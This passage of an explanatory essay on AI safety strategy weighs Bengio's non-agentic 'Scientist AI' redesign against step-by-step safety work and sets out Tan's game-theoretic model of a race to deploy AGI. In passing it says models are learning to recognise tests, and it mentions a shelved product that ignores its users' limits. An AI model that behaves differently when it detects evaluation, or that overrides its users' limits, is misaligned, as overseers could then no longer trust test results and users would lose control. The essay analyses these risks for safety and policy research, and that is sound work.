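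The long version's strongest guarantees hold only in the limit, as computing power increases. A real neural network would only approximate the right probabilities, and might do so badly in situations not covered by its training data. A guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so the redesign would have to keep pace with the systems it was meant to restrain. A user could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and then doing it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that technical safeguards would need support from law and treaties.

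Supporters of step-by-step work can say that they are improving the systems people already use, and that they soon learn whether a change has helped. Even a very safe redesign might have few users if it turned out to be less useful. The weakness of the step-by-step approach is that it relies on tests, which models are learning to recognise.

A rough calculation helps to compare the two. Suppose dangerous systems are five years away and step-by-step work has an even chance of making them safe. A redesign has a 30 percent chance of being viable and would take ten years on average if it is. The chance that it is ready in time is

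0.3 × (1 − e^(−5/10)) ≈ 0.12.

If the two efforts are independent and companies adopt the redesign as soon as it is ready, pursuing both raises the chance of safety from 50 to about 56 percent. The gain disappears if the redesign draws so many researchers away from work on existing systems that that work's chance of success drops to 43 percent. The gain is larger if the redesign would work in exactly the cases where tests fail. If dangerous systems were ten years away instead of five, the redesign's chance of being ready would rise to 19 percent, so a general slowdown would help the slower project as well.

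### Racing under a shared danger

Companies might not wait for a safer design even if they all feared a catastrophe. A model first posted in 2025, which Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents in a later draft, describes how this could happen. Two players race to deploy AGI. The winner pays a cost I and gets a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it isn't safe, both players suffer damage D. In the simplest version the loser gets no prize, so the expected payoffs are

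winner: πV − (1 − π)D − I

loser: −(1 − π)D.

The winner's payoff exceeds the loser's by πV − I. The damage doesn't affect this difference because every player suffers it, no matter which one deploys. With V = 10, π = 0.8 and I = 1, the payoffs are as follows.

| Damage to each player | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −3 | −10 | 0 |
| 100 | −13 | −20 | 0 |

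In both rows, a player is better off by 7 deploying than letting the rival deploy, although both players would prefer that nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". It covers prizes between 1.25 and 13.75 when D is 50, and extends to 26.25 when D is 100. In this model, greater danger widens the range of prizes for which racing is a mistake but doesn't slow the race.

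The result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy anyway. Let r be the probability that it does so if the other player waits. When D is 50, waiting is worth −10r, so deploying is better only if r is above 30 percent. When D is 100, r has to be above 65 percent. For any prize in the suicide region, the rule is to deploy only if

r > 1 − (πV − I) / ((1 − π)D).

So a larger catastrophe does deter a player, unless its rival is certain to go ahead. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint becomes stable once the danger exceeds the advantage of going first. He answers that their model describes players who haven't started racing, while his describes a race already under way. That difference is real, but even during a race a player may doubt that its rival will deploy, and inspections or a credible agreement could increase that doubt.

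He also starts by assuming that both players are equally safe. If one believes its own system is more likely to be safe, the value it places on going first rises by D times the difference in probability. A player that believes it is five percentage points safer adds 2.5 to that value when D is 50, and 5 when D is 100. Both rivals can believe they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong. By the same formula, a player that believes its rival's system is safer has a reason to hold back.

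In the model, the chance that AGI is safe rises with research time τ as π = 1 − e^(−λτ). If λ is 5 percent a year, that chance is 48 percent for an AGI that arrives after Goertzel's 13 years and 81 percent for one that arrives after 33. Saving the twenty years, as Goertzel hoped to do, would also mean twenty fewer years of safety research. But Tan treats λ as fixed, and researchers might learn faster once they have advanced systems to study, which would favour building some of them earlier.

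OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable product, despite being in a close race. That decision is consistent with the race model, because a product that ignores its users' limits can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. Those losses fall on the company that deploys it, so they don't cancel out as shared damage does.

Tan would use the same kind of private cost to slow the race by requiring a company to deposit money before deployment. The company would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D to make the company's incentives match society's. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this if D is a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would still help. He also proposes guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. In the example with D at 50, that share would have to be about 48 percent to remove the incentive to deploy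 too early.

Inspections that show how far along each rival is would reduce the danger while the runner-up is years behind, because the leader would know it had time for a slower, safer design. Near the end of the race, they could make things worse, because a runner-up that learned it was about to lose everything might deploy whatever system it had, unless it was sure of a share in the prize.
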